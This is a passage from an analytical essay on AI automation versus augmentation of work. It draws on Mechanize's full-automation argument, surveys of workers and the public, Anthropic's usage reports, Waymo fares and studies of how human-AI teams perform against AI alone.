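The example works best where the machine needs no help and buyers care only about the result. If each robot gets stuck once a day and a person has to free it, a thousand robots need a small staff. If that staff can't grow, the supply of workers again limits the business, though at a much larger size. Hotels also have a limited number of rooms to clean. Barnett and colleagues nevertheless say that the logic applies to virtually every job, because a machine can in principle perform any task. That supports the claim that full automation is possible, but to show that it will win everywhere, they would also need evidence that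 machines will become cheap enough for every task and that buyers will accept them.

They go further and call the outcome inevitable, arguing that nobody has managed to hold back a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They therefore see the choice between building assistants and building agents as a false one, and think people can only decide whether to speed up automation or wait for others to do it.

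Mechanize has a direct interest in this conclusion because its business is training agents to do people's jobs, and investors are more likely to back a project that they think cannot fail. *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) described the potential market as "absurdly large", noting that workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year. The company's interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

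### Would people want to refuse?

If full automation would make nearly everyone better off, voters might have little reason to resist it. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that it would, even though they accept that wages would collapse, possibly to less than people need to survive. They expect people to live on investments, rent and government payments instead. They also expect rapid medical progress that could extend billions of lives. Defenders of human work rarely consider that delaying automation would delay this progress too.

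Barnett and colleagues cite the decline of child labour as a precedent for full automation. Farm children once had to work because their families needed the income. Machines made families richer, children went to school instead, and governments banned most of the work they used to do. Public social spending has also grown as countries have become richer, from less than 10 per cent of national income in the early twentieth century to between 15 and 35 per cent in developed countries today. Barnett and colleagues think full automation would increase output tenfold, as a very conservative estimate. They calculate that if American tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

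The comparison with children is less reassuring than it looks, because children who stopped working depended on parents who loved them and still earned wages, while people in a fully automated economy would depend on whoever owned or taxed the machines. Barnett and colleagues reply that rich people have surprisingly little control over politics, since they have failed to prevent progressive taxes and large welfare programmes. But all the evidence for this comes from economies that needed workers, and Brynjolfsson argues that people lose influence when that need disappears.

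In the essay, Barnett and colleagues also compare humanity to the citizens of Qatar, who receive generous benefits, and AI to the country's migrants, who make up about 94 per cent of the workforce. Qatar shows that a small group can live well on other people's work, but also that a state can reserve its benefits for those it recognises as citizens. Barnett and colleagues admit that people who own almost nothing might live badly or even starve, but consider the risk small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies". Most people are not citizens of such democracies, and they have good reason to want guarantees before they give up their bargaining power.

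Full automation could therefore be desirable even if a sensible public would not accept it on present terms. Many people would presumably take $150,000 a year and a longer life over their current job, but Mechanize cannot promise them that income, though it can build agents.

### The forklift and the person as product

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, disputes Gwern's view that tools and agents are rivals. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), he compares a large language model to a forklift, which adds to its driver's strength but has no goals of its own. He later replied to Gwern that the question is more about specialisation than competition. Agents would have their uses, but the hard part of turning computation into intelligence would happen in "pretraining", when a model learns to predict text from a fixed collection. A small amount of further training would then turn that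 model into a chatbot or an agent. Barak put pretraining's share of the computation at 99.9 per cent.

Pretraining has an advantage, because a model that predicts text can learn something from every word, while an agent that works for an hour may learn only whether it succeeded. But pretraining's share of training has shrunk, and Barak's 99.9 per cent is out of date for at least some leading models. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the same pretrained model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months got its improvements from later training, particularly reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* announced a coding model whose later training used more computation than the pretraining of the model it was built on.

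His idea of specialisation has held up better. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to solve chess puzzles. For one model, the best share of computation for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total budget grew, which favours Gwern. But models with more pretraining also learned faster from reinforcement learning, so each kind of training made the other more useful.

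Reinforcement learning also reliably improved the models' chances of solving a puzzle at the first attempt, but among the larger models it barely changed their chances of finding a solution in sixteen attempts. More pretraining often improved those chances more. An autonomous agent usually needs to be right the first time, while an adviser can offer several suggestions and let a person choose. If these results hold outside chess, developers who want good advisers may spend their money differently from those who want good agents.

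None of this guarantees people a role in the work. Barak himself says that the forklift's driver could be another AI, and that he isn't arguing that people must always stay in the loop.

Another objection is to Gwern's assumption that everyone wants the outcome and nobody wants the process. A hiker wants to climb the mountain, not just be at the top, and a student who wants to learn to write gains nothing from a finished essay. In these cases, and in what Imas calls the relational sector, following the speed-up formula would be a mistake. Taking the musician out of a concert saves the musician's time but changes what the audience gets.

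This reply supports the survival of human work in particular tasks more than in whole industries, and it doesn't establish how well the remaining work would pay. In a working paper that discusses such "nostalgic jobs", Korinek (2022) accepts that governments might encourage work if it strengthens social connections or political stability, but conjectures that society would eventually do better to provide those benefits in other ways. Leicht is more worried about a future in which human work becomes "a feel-good channel for welfare payments". That warning is about a later stage, because Leicht expects people to keep a comparative advantage in some tasks for the foreseeable future.

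### How the forecast has fared

For years after 2016, Gwern's forecast looked doubtful, because the most impressive systems were language models that answered a question and then did nothing until the next one. In *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a 2023 forum discussion, one commenter judged that Karnofsky and Gwern had both been fairly wrong, because AI had become far more general than believers in specialised tools had expected but remained "extremely non-agentic". Another commenter still thought that agents were the default, but would admit to having been very wrong if the best systems in five years were still basically autocomplete, unable to take long series of actions without people, and nobody had deliberately held them back.

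The main part of that test came out in favour of agents in less than four years. The best agents can now finish some tasks that would take a person a week, and reinforcement learning played a large part in this, much as Gwern expected. But much of their general knowledge came first from predicting human text, which Gwern had treated as the weaker method. In a later note in the essay, Gwern acknowledges how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. Gwern had also called reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, so combining the two methods fits the essay's argument reasonably well.

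The economic forecast is harder to judge. Gwern predicted that buyers would systematically prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", and added that regulation or the fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop their adoption. Agents were considerably worse for most of the past decade, so their slow adoption neither supported nor undermined the forecast. In software, they are now good enough for buyers' choices to count as evidence. Developers have handed agents most of the code writing and a growing share of the checking, but people still decide what to build and, at the company that He and colleagues studied, still look at most of the code.

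## Do people choose the partnership they say they want?

Outside software, most of the evidence about what people want from AI comes from surveys. Nearly everyone accepts AI as an assistant, but many people would also accept full automation if it worked well enough. Records of what people do with AI are less complete, and many come from companies that sell AI.

### Jobs the public would give to machines

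Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Each participant rated a sample of the occupations twice, first for AI as it is and then for AI that outperforms people at lower cost. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that the public supported automating 30 per cent of the occupations in the first case and 58 per cent in the second. Support for AI as an aid hardly changed between the two cases. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) reports that 94 per cent of respondents favoured using current AI to help people work, and nearly 96 per cent favoured the better version.

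About 12 per cent of occupations stayed off-limits to AI however well it performed. They include clergy, childcare workers, therapists, funeral directors, athletes and artists. Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance on a scale from 1 to 7. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists scores of 5.91 for replacing clergy with AI, 5.86 for childcare workers and 2.17 for file clerks.

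Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance concerns performance, not principle, and will therefore fade as AI improves. The rise in support for automation from 30 to 58 per cent of occupations partly supports this. The public currently does not support automation in 70 per cent of occupations. Better and cheaper AI would change that in 28 per cent of all occupations, while moral objections account for another 12 per cent. In the remaining 30 per cent, which include bakers and nuclear reactor operators, people were still ambivalent about an AI that did the job better, but they did not find the idea repugnant. Performance therefore explains more than twice as much of the resistance as principle, but a large part has no clear explanation. Some respondents may have doubted that such an AI could exist, or worried about the people who would lose their jobs.

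The 94 per cent figure also does not show that people prefer assistance to automation, because a respondent could approve of AI both as an aid to clerks and as a replacement for them. The survey did not ask people about their own occupations, either. Riley accepts that such answers are easy to give hypothetically, and that "maybe people won't be as comfortable when it actually starts happening".

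People who oppose AI on principle may have influence out of proportion to their numbers, because a small group can organise a boycott even if it has little effect on the average response. In the two studies reported in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said that proof of its benefits would not change their minds.

Public opinion would also protect some workers much better than others. Friis and Riley found that the occupations in which people resist AI tend to pay more, and that they employ a disproportionate number of white and female workers. Cashiers and conveyor operators would get little protection, because the public already accepts more automation of their work than AI can deliver.

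### What workers would hand over

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that they did themselves. The Stanford team collected the answers between January and May 2025 in a database called WORKBank. Workers first considered whether they enjoyed a task and whether automating it might cost them their job. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they wanted AI to do it for them completely.

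Workers' average rating of their desire for automation was above the midpoint for 46.1 per cent of tasks. Only about 7 per cent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6 per cent averaged 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers in arts, design and media were the most reluctant, favouring automation for only 17.1 per cent of their tasks. Several were happy to let AI manage their projects but not create anything.

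WORKBank's best-known result is about partnership. Shao and colleagues devised a five-level Human Agency Scale and asked workers to place each task on it:

| Level | The researchers' definition | The answer workers could choose |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | AI handles the task alone | No collaboration needed |
| H2 | AI needs minimal human input | Limited collaboration needed |
| H3 | Person and AI are equal partners and outperform either alone | Moderate collaboration needed |
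| H4 | AI needs human input to complete the task | Considerable collaboration needed |
| H5 | AI cannot function without continuous human involvement | Essential collaboration needed |

H3 was the most common level in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2 per cent), and the paper describes it as the level workers desire. But workers were asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", not how much they wanted. An accountant who hates expense reports might still answer "considerable" because AI gets them wrong. If AI improved, the answer would fall to "none" even though the accountant's preferences hadn't changed. The question also began by supposing that AI would "assist", which may have steered people away from the bottom of the scale.

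AI experts rated the same tasks. Workers thought more human involvement was needed than the experts did on 47.5 per cent of tasks, agreed with them on 26.9 per cent and thought less was needed on the rest. Workers may have wanted to stay involved where they weren't needed, or they may have underestimated AI. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Of the workers who expressed fear or other negative feelings about using AI, 45 per cent didn't trust it to be accurate or capable, while 23 per cent feared losing their job. Both workers and experts were also judging the AI of early 2025, which was much weaker than today's.

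In a much larger survey, many people wanted neither partnership nor automation. Anthropic (2026) had the polling company YouGov ask 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 how much AI involvement they wanted in their own job for each of 14 kinds of task. For most of the tasks, a majority wanted none. Three-quarters thought AI was at least as good as people at research, yet nearly half wanted no AI in their own research.

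Even so, people were more willing to use AI for tasks they thought it did well. This fits Friis and Riley's result, but it compares different tasks at one time, so it does not show that people will change their minds. Daily users of AI at work were also less worried about job losses than people who never used it, by 54 to 70 per cent. Experience may have reassured them, or worried people may have avoided using AI.

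Some workers may want the income more than the work. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. Only 26 per cent valued their job mainly for pay and benefits. The others cared most about its purpose, the company of other people or its status. But a majority of workers would leave their job if they were guaranteed an income equal to their current salary, and only a fifth would stay if that income were 120 per cent of their salary.

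Those answers suggest that many workers want partnership with AI only while they need a wage. But they do not show that a payment would replace everything else people get from work. Among those who valued their job for its purpose, 57 per cent would spend the freed time volunteering or caring for others, and nearly a quarter would not leave for any amount offered. Jacobs therefore argues that a basic income may be necessary but insufficient. People who thought AI was likely to automate their job would accept a smaller income to leave it, perhaps because they saw less value in keeping a job under threat.

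### What customers and voters ask for

Customers who ask for a person often just need their problem solved. In June 2026 more than 70 per cent of Americans wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in various fields, according to WDBO's *Hate AI support?* (2026). That month, *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) described a survey of 1,001 American adults for Parloa, which sells AI customer service agents. Only 13.6 per cent trusted AI with complex requests, and more than half said they had tried to get round a chatbot. But 85 per cent said they would be very or somewhat likely to embrace an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten.

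Parloa has an obvious interest in that last answer, but the answer is still plausible. Respondents' most common complaint was bots that didn't understand them, slightly ahead of long waits on hold, and a better bot could fix both. The demand for a right to a human is also compatible with that answer, because customers who like a system that usually works still need a person when it fails.

Eight in ten Americans think the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, according to the AP-NORC poll described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). In the same poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, and respondents had little confidence in either party to manage its effect on jobs, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*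 found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

"Human control" can mean several things. One voter might want a person to approve every insurance claim, while another wants someone to be able to shut down a dangerous system but doesn't care who handles claims. A poll that groups these two views together overstates support for partnership at work.

*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a survey in 11 countries that helps separate concern about jobs from concern about human involvement. Respondents considered several scenarios in which firms introduced AI. Support for strict rules was highest when workers lost their jobs and firms made no extra profit, and it fell sharply when new jobs appeared at the same time. This pattern held across the political spectrum. Respondents took the survey in spring 2024, before most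 people had heard of AI agents, but their answers suggest that many voters would accept an autonomous system if it came with enough new jobs.

### What Anthropic's usage reports measure

Anthropic publishes regular reports on how people use its model, Claude. In early 2025, the first of them counted 57 per cent of conversations as augmentation and 43 per cent as automation. Software reads each conversation, so that Anthropic's staff don't have to, and assigns it to one of five patterns:

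| Pattern | Example | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | "Translate this document" | Automation |
| Feedback loop | The user asks for an edited email, then for a more casual version | Automation |
| Task iteration | The user and Claude develop a business plan together | Augmentation |
| Learning | The user asks how a tax rule works | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks Claude to check a finished calculation | Augmentation |

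Some of these distinctions are subtle. The person with the email reads each version and decides when it is good enough, as they would with an assistive tool, but the conversation counts as automation.

By Anthropic's September 2025 report, automation in the consumer app had risen to 49 per cent and augmentation had fallen to 47. In the January 2026 report, augmentation was ahead again, by 52 per cent to 45. In *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), Axios took this to mean that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs.

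Automation is much more common among businesses that build Claude into their own software through its programming interface, or API. Anthropic classified 77 per cent of this traffic as automation in September 2025. The share is high partly because the API suits tasks that need no conversation, such as processing thousands of invoices. The figure also doesn't show whether anyone checks Claude's work afterwards, for example by reviewing each invoice before the firm pays it.

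A stable split in the consumer app can also hide a move towards autonomy, because people may do their automated work elsewhere. A year before its newest report (2026), Anthropic mostly saw conversations between a user and an assistant. Users now increasingly give Claude long tasks through Claude Code, designed for programming, and Cowork, for other office work. Writing a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of exchanges with the model in chat or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

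Anthropic also rates how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions average 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork conversations. About two-thirds of the difference is because people delegate more on the same kinds of task in Claude Code, and the rest is because they use it for different tasks. The gap persists when the model is the same. Giving people a product designed for delegation therefore seems to change how they work, even if the AI is no more capable.

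Even a perfect classification of conversations would not show whether a job survives. When translators discuss AI drafts and correct them line by line, every conversation counts as augmentation, but their agency may then need fewer translators, as with the aircraft inspections. An accountant who gives AI all the expense reports with a one-line instruction is counted as automating the work, but might spend the time saved advising clients and so still have a job, possibly a better one.

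Counting conversations also gives a five-minute chat the same weight as an afternoon's work by an agent. If 60 of 100 sessions are five-minute collaborations and the other 40 are two-hour tasks that AI does alone, augmentation makes up 60 per cent of sessions but only about 6 per cent of the time. As agents work longer, counting conversations becomes a worse guide to how much of the work is collaborative.

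Anthropic's newest report also includes a survey of about 9,700 users, linked to records of how they use Claude. When asked what they hoped an AI-shaped economy would look like in ten years, over half described people working with AI or keeping meaningful careers. Just over half hoped that AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs. Many people want both, and they don't see automating a task as the opposite of partnership.

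Users who delegated the most were also the most optimistic about what AI would do for their pay, job security and sense of meaning at work. This may be because enthusiasts delegate more, although the result held after Anthropic controlled for how long each person had used Claude. The respondents were far from typical workers. Only 12 per cent were women, and about 30 per cent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American employees. They worried more about junior colleagues' jobs than their own, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job within a year above 60 per cent.

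### Partnership with fewer newcomers

The worry about junior staff has some support from employers. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, where people described few layoffs but less hiring. A firm can therefore give all its employees an AI assistant, lay off none of them, and still employ fewer people in five years. Usage reports leave out the people it never hired, who also have no colleagues to complain on their behalf.

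Anthropic has hired a smaller share of junior technical staff as its use of agents has grown. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Human attention has become the bottleneck, because even employees outside technical roles would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff therefore build tools to monitor the agents without reading all their output. They still take part in the work but see a shrinking share of it, as did the reviewers at the software company in He and colleagues' study.

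Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88 per cent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is good evidence that partnership remains the normal way to work at one of the leading AI companies, but poor evidence that the company prefers it. DeepMind said that the changes *needed* a person, so it may stop involving people when it no longer has to. The figure also covers a wide range of contributions, because steering could mean anything from correcting an agent once to designing a whole system.

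How much workers rely on AI depends on who can see them using it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with AI recommendations. The workers were competing for a contract extension that depended on an evaluator's feedback. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often and did the job less well. Records of AI use therefore reflect workers' concern for their reputation as well as their opinion of the tool, and some people may limit their use of AI for the sake of appearances.

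Other workers resist in secret. In an April 2026 survey reported by Fortune (2026), 29 per cent of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Some refused to use the tools or deliberately produced poor work to make AI look ineffective. But the survey also counted using AI systems the employer had not approved as sabotage. Employees who did this presumably wanted a different AI, or more freedom to choose one, so the figure overstates opposition to AI itself. One of the survey's two sponsors, Writer, sells AI to businesses, so it has an interest in presenting resistance as a problem to solve.

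Surveys also find that workers both fear AI and use it. *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) found that 83 per cent of American adults expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, yet 66 per cent of workers were comfortable using it at work or would welcome it with more training. Of those who used language models in their job, 46 per cent said that doing the job better was a very important reason, and 30 per cent said the same of their employer's expectations. A worker can reasonably use AI to do their job better and still fear what will happen when everyone has it.

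### Riding without a driver

Customers can rarely choose between a human service and an automated one at known prices, but taxi passengers in San Francisco can. They can use Uber or Lyft to hire a driver who uses navigation and lane-keeping software, and so already works in partnership with AI. They can also hire a driverless car from Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet. Waymo says it provided 15 million rides in 2025, and by February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 a week in six American metropolitan areas.

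Within Waymo's San Francisco service area, its share of spending on ride-hailing rose from nothing in August 2023 to 27 per cent in April 2025, by the estimates of the research firm YipitData. It did this without being cheaper. Obi, a service that compares fares, found these averages in the San Francisco area:

| Company | Spring 2025 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 |
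| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 |

In spring 2025, a Waymo ride cost 31 per cent more than an Uber. Waymo passengers have no driver to tip, but even with a 15 per cent tip, the Uber would have cost $17.92, about $2.50 less than the Waymo. By the winter, an Uber with the same percentage tip would have cost $20.09, slightly more than a Waymo.

Some customers paid extra to travel without a driver, perhaps because they liked the privacy, the newer cars or the novelty, which wears off. Most of the spending still went to cars with drivers, though some of those passengers would have taken a Waymo if one had been nearby or cheaper. The example shows that people can be willing to pay to avoid human service, and that they may not know this about themselves until they have tried the alternative, but it does not extend to therapists or musicians.

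In February 2024, the payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was hiring people again so that customers could always speak to a person. Klarna kept the assistant, however, and said that by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

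Klarna restored the option of talking to a person, which takes far fewer staff than having people answer every call. If one customer in ten uses the option, and their problems take no longer than average, the company can meet that demand with a tenth of its former staff. Harder problems take longer, so the real number would be higher. Even so, a firm can give customers what they ask for in a survey and still automate most of the work.

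### One person with three interests

The same person often fears automation as a worker, buys it as a customer and wants it slowed as a voter. Someone who assesses insurance claims may want AI to draft decisions and a human assessor to make the final ones. After a car accident, that person wants their own claim settled quickly and a lower premium next year. At an election, they may support a candidate who promises to protect jobs, including those of people whose services they no longer buy.

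This is consistent, because the stakes differ in each role. As a worker, the assessor could lose a whole salary. As a customer, they save a small amount on each of many services, and whether they buy from a person or a machine has almost no effect on anyone's job. As a voter, they can express a preference without directly paying for it, which is one reason support for human work looks higher in polls than in purchases. Few pollsters ask how much extra people would pay to keep a person doing the work.

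Suppose an economy has a hundred equally large occupations. Everyone earns $50,000 a year and spends it evenly, $500 on the services of each occupation. Machines then become able to do the work of any occupation for $300 per customer. Each time customers switch to a machine, they save $200 each, and one worker in a hundred loses a job. If they switch for all hundred occupations and nobody finds other work, everyone saves $20,000 a year but loses a $50,000 income. Each purchase makes sense for the person making it, because the job at risk is nearly always someone else's.

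The $300 that customers still pay for each service goes to whoever owns and runs the machines. If all of it were profit and everybody received an equal share, each person would have $30,000, exactly enough to buy all hundred services without working. Some people would welcome this, and most of those Jacobs surveyed would give up their job for a guaranteed income. But people can't bring about this equal distribution through what they choose to buy. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 59 per cent of Americans think the wealth AI generates should be widely shared, but only 11 per cent of workers are highly confident that government agencies would help if AI significantly affected their jobs.

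In practice, displaced workers often find other jobs and new occupations appear, so the losses would usually be smaller than in the example. The example still shows why purchases are an unreliable guide to what people want for society as a whole. A law can apply to all hundred occupations at once, which no single purchase can do. A person can therefore buy the cheaper automated service today and vote for a law banning it tomorrow without contradicting themselves.

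## Does a person still add value when the AI is better?

A law that kept people in every occupation would do society little harm if people working with AI did better work than AI alone. If they did worse work, keeping them involved would give patients worse diagnoses and customers worse advice. Voters might accept that, but they ought to know about it. The evidence suggests that people working with AI often do worse than AI alone, though this depends on the task and on how the person and the AI divide the work.

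### Teams against the better partner

A team of a person and an AI can beat the person working alone and still lose to the AI working alone. Researchers call it synergy when the team beats both. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for synergy in 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured gaps in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, teams beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner was better alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team scored at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results.

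The average hides two opposite results. When the person was better than the AI, the team beat both of them, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the team fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and her co-authors illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
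| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Their proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, the person made the final decision, even when the AI was better at the task. If the pattern holds, each improvement in AI moves some tasks from the first row of the table to the second.

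Creative work looked more promising. Teams beat the better partner by 0.19 when producing something open-ended, such as a text or an image, but fell 0.27 short when choosing between fixed options. The gain could have been due to chance, since only 34 results involved open-ended tasks, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably wasn't.

Most of this AI predates chatbots, so the study is dated. In October the same researchers published an update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find, read and code the experiments. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, teams beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI by itself, teams did 0.35 worse than the better partner alone. That shortfall is larger than in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and the new shortfall shrinks to 0.20 without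 the outlying experiments. So there is no good evidence that teams have got worse relative to the better partner, or that generative AI has fixed the problem.

The update includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take a long time to publish, so it has little evidence on models from the past few months. It does contain one hopeful finding, that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The experiments were not designed to test whether dividing the work caused the improvement, but two other studies that looked closely at how people use AI advice also suggest that dividing the work helps.

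### What radiologists did with good advice

CheXpert is an AI model that estimates from a chest X-ray how likely a patient is to have various conditions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past cases. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers scored every diagnosis against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

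The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, while seeing clinical history did. Autor and Manyika wrote in The Atlantic that the tool made radiologists less accurate. That overstates the result, because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Diagnoses improved when the AI's predictions were confident and got worse when they were uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure and made confident radiologists less accurate.

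The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but they made two mistakes in combining these with their own view. First, they gave the AI too little weight, which wastes good advice but can't by itself make a diagnosis worse than it would have been without the advice. Second, they treated the AI as an independent second opinion, even though they were both looking at the same X-ray. This second mistake can make a diagnosis worse.

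Suppose a condition affects one patient in ten, and a faint shadow on the X-ray is four times as common in patients who have it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should raise the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31 per cent. The AI detects the same shadow and also reports 31 per cent. If the radiologist counts this as new evidence, they will raise the odds again to 16:9, or 64 per cent, and diagnose a patient who probably doesn't have the condition.

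Agarwal and his co-authors calculate that, given these mistakes, the best policy would send most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. Many more cases would go to radiologists using the AI if they combined the information correctly, so training might make the combination more useful. A different tool might also help. Moehring suggests in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that a slightly weaker AI could work better with a doctor if it learned from information the doctor had not already seen.

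CheXpert dates from 2019 and used only the image, so its failure to help is better evidence of how people use advice than of what medical AI can do now.

### Sharing out the cases

If people combine their judgment with AI badly, a firm can avoid asking them to. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this on fact-checking. Participants with no special training judged whether statements were true, with access to the internet, and GPT-4o gave a probability for each statement. The researchers compared several ways of dividing the work:

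| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A person, without AI | 68.9% |
| A person who always sees the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| AI alone | about 73.3% |
| AI when it is confident, otherwise a person without AI | 74.7% |
| AI when it is confident, otherwise a person who sees its assessment | 74.9% |

Both of the last two arrangements beat AI alone, so people did add value here, by taking the cases that were hard for the AI. Showing them the AI's assessment of those cases made almost no further difference. The usual form of assistance, in which a person makes every decision with AI advice, did slightly worse than AI alone.

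In the table, requiring that a person always decides is 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the best arrangement, which means 26 more mistakes in every thousand statements. Some people would happily accept that to keep machines from ruling on what is true, but they might feel differently if the mistakes were about tumours.

The participants went wrong mostly by trusting their own judgment too much. Unlike the radiologists, they gave the AI's assessment about the right weight.

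GPT-4o was a leading model in 2024. The researchers also estimated the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, without rerunning the experiment. The best arrangement would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though a much smaller share than with GPT-4o, and would be only negligibly more accurate than AI alone. In two years, the accuracy that amateur fact-checkers could add had almost disappeared, though professionals might have continued to improve accuracy for longer.

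### Two amateurs and three computers

Chess is the usual example of a partnership between people and computers that worked and then stopped working. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov with both players allowed to consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier at rapid chess without computers. In 2005, an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs running three computers won it, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machine mattered more than the strength of either partner.

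The advantage lasted perhaps another ten years. A team of people and computers won a large freestyle event in 2014, but a computer playing alone won one in 2017. Chess programs are now so much stronger than any person that a player who overrules one usually makes a worse move. In top-level correspondence chess, which allows computers and gives players days to think, nearly every game is a draw, so a person has hardly any chance to show an advantage.

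The evidence for this history is thin. There were few tournaments and few strong entrants, and nobody compared the same program on the same hardware with and without a person. A team could run several programs and spend its time on the positions where the programs disagreed, so some of what looked like human judgment may have been extra computing power. There is also no event that marks the year people stopped helping.

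Even so, people seem to have kept adding value for a decade or more after computers became the better players, which is longer than the results on hotel reviews would suggest. But the freestyle winners were unusual in having spent years learning how their programs failed. Most employees will not have that long with one model before the next replaces it.

Chess also lacks much of what makes jobs difficult. Its goal is fixed and known, whereas a client who asks for a better website may not know what would count as better. Managers rarely have all the facts, while chess players can see the whole board. A chess program can play millions of practice games without risk to anyone, but surgeons and diplomats can't practise that way. Surgeons may also have to answer to a patient's family for their mistakes, and nobody has that responsibility for a lost game. A chess move works whether or not anyone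 agrees with it, but a good plan for reorganising a hospital fails if the nurses won't follow it.

These differences give people more to contribute than they have in chess, but not all of them improve the work. Making a person responsible, for example, gives others someone to blame or sue, but it improves decisions only if it makes that person check them.

### Paying someone to check a machine that is nearly always right

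In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described a "human-AI contracting paradox", in which better AI makes it more expensive to motivate people to check its work.

A simplified example shows how this works. A reviewer receives a payment *R* for every item that turns out to be correct and nothing for the others. The firm can't see whether the reviewer has looked. Checking an item costs the reviewer $1 in time and effort and catches 80 per cent of the AI's errors. If the AI errs with probability *p*, checking raises the chance of being paid by 0.8*p*, so the reviewer gains from it only if

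$$0.8\,p\,R \ge 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad R \ge \frac{1}{0.8\,p}$$

| AI's error rate | Payment needed per correct item | Checking is worth its $1 cost if an error costs at least | The firm gains from paying for it if an error costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 | $25 | about $620 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | $1,250 | about $1.56 million |

The payments are so large because the reviewer also collects them for everything the AI got right. In the second row, a reviewer who never checks anything still gets paid 999 times in a thousand. Errors costing between $1,250 and $1.56 million would be worth $1 of attention, but a firm that pays this way will rationally let them through.

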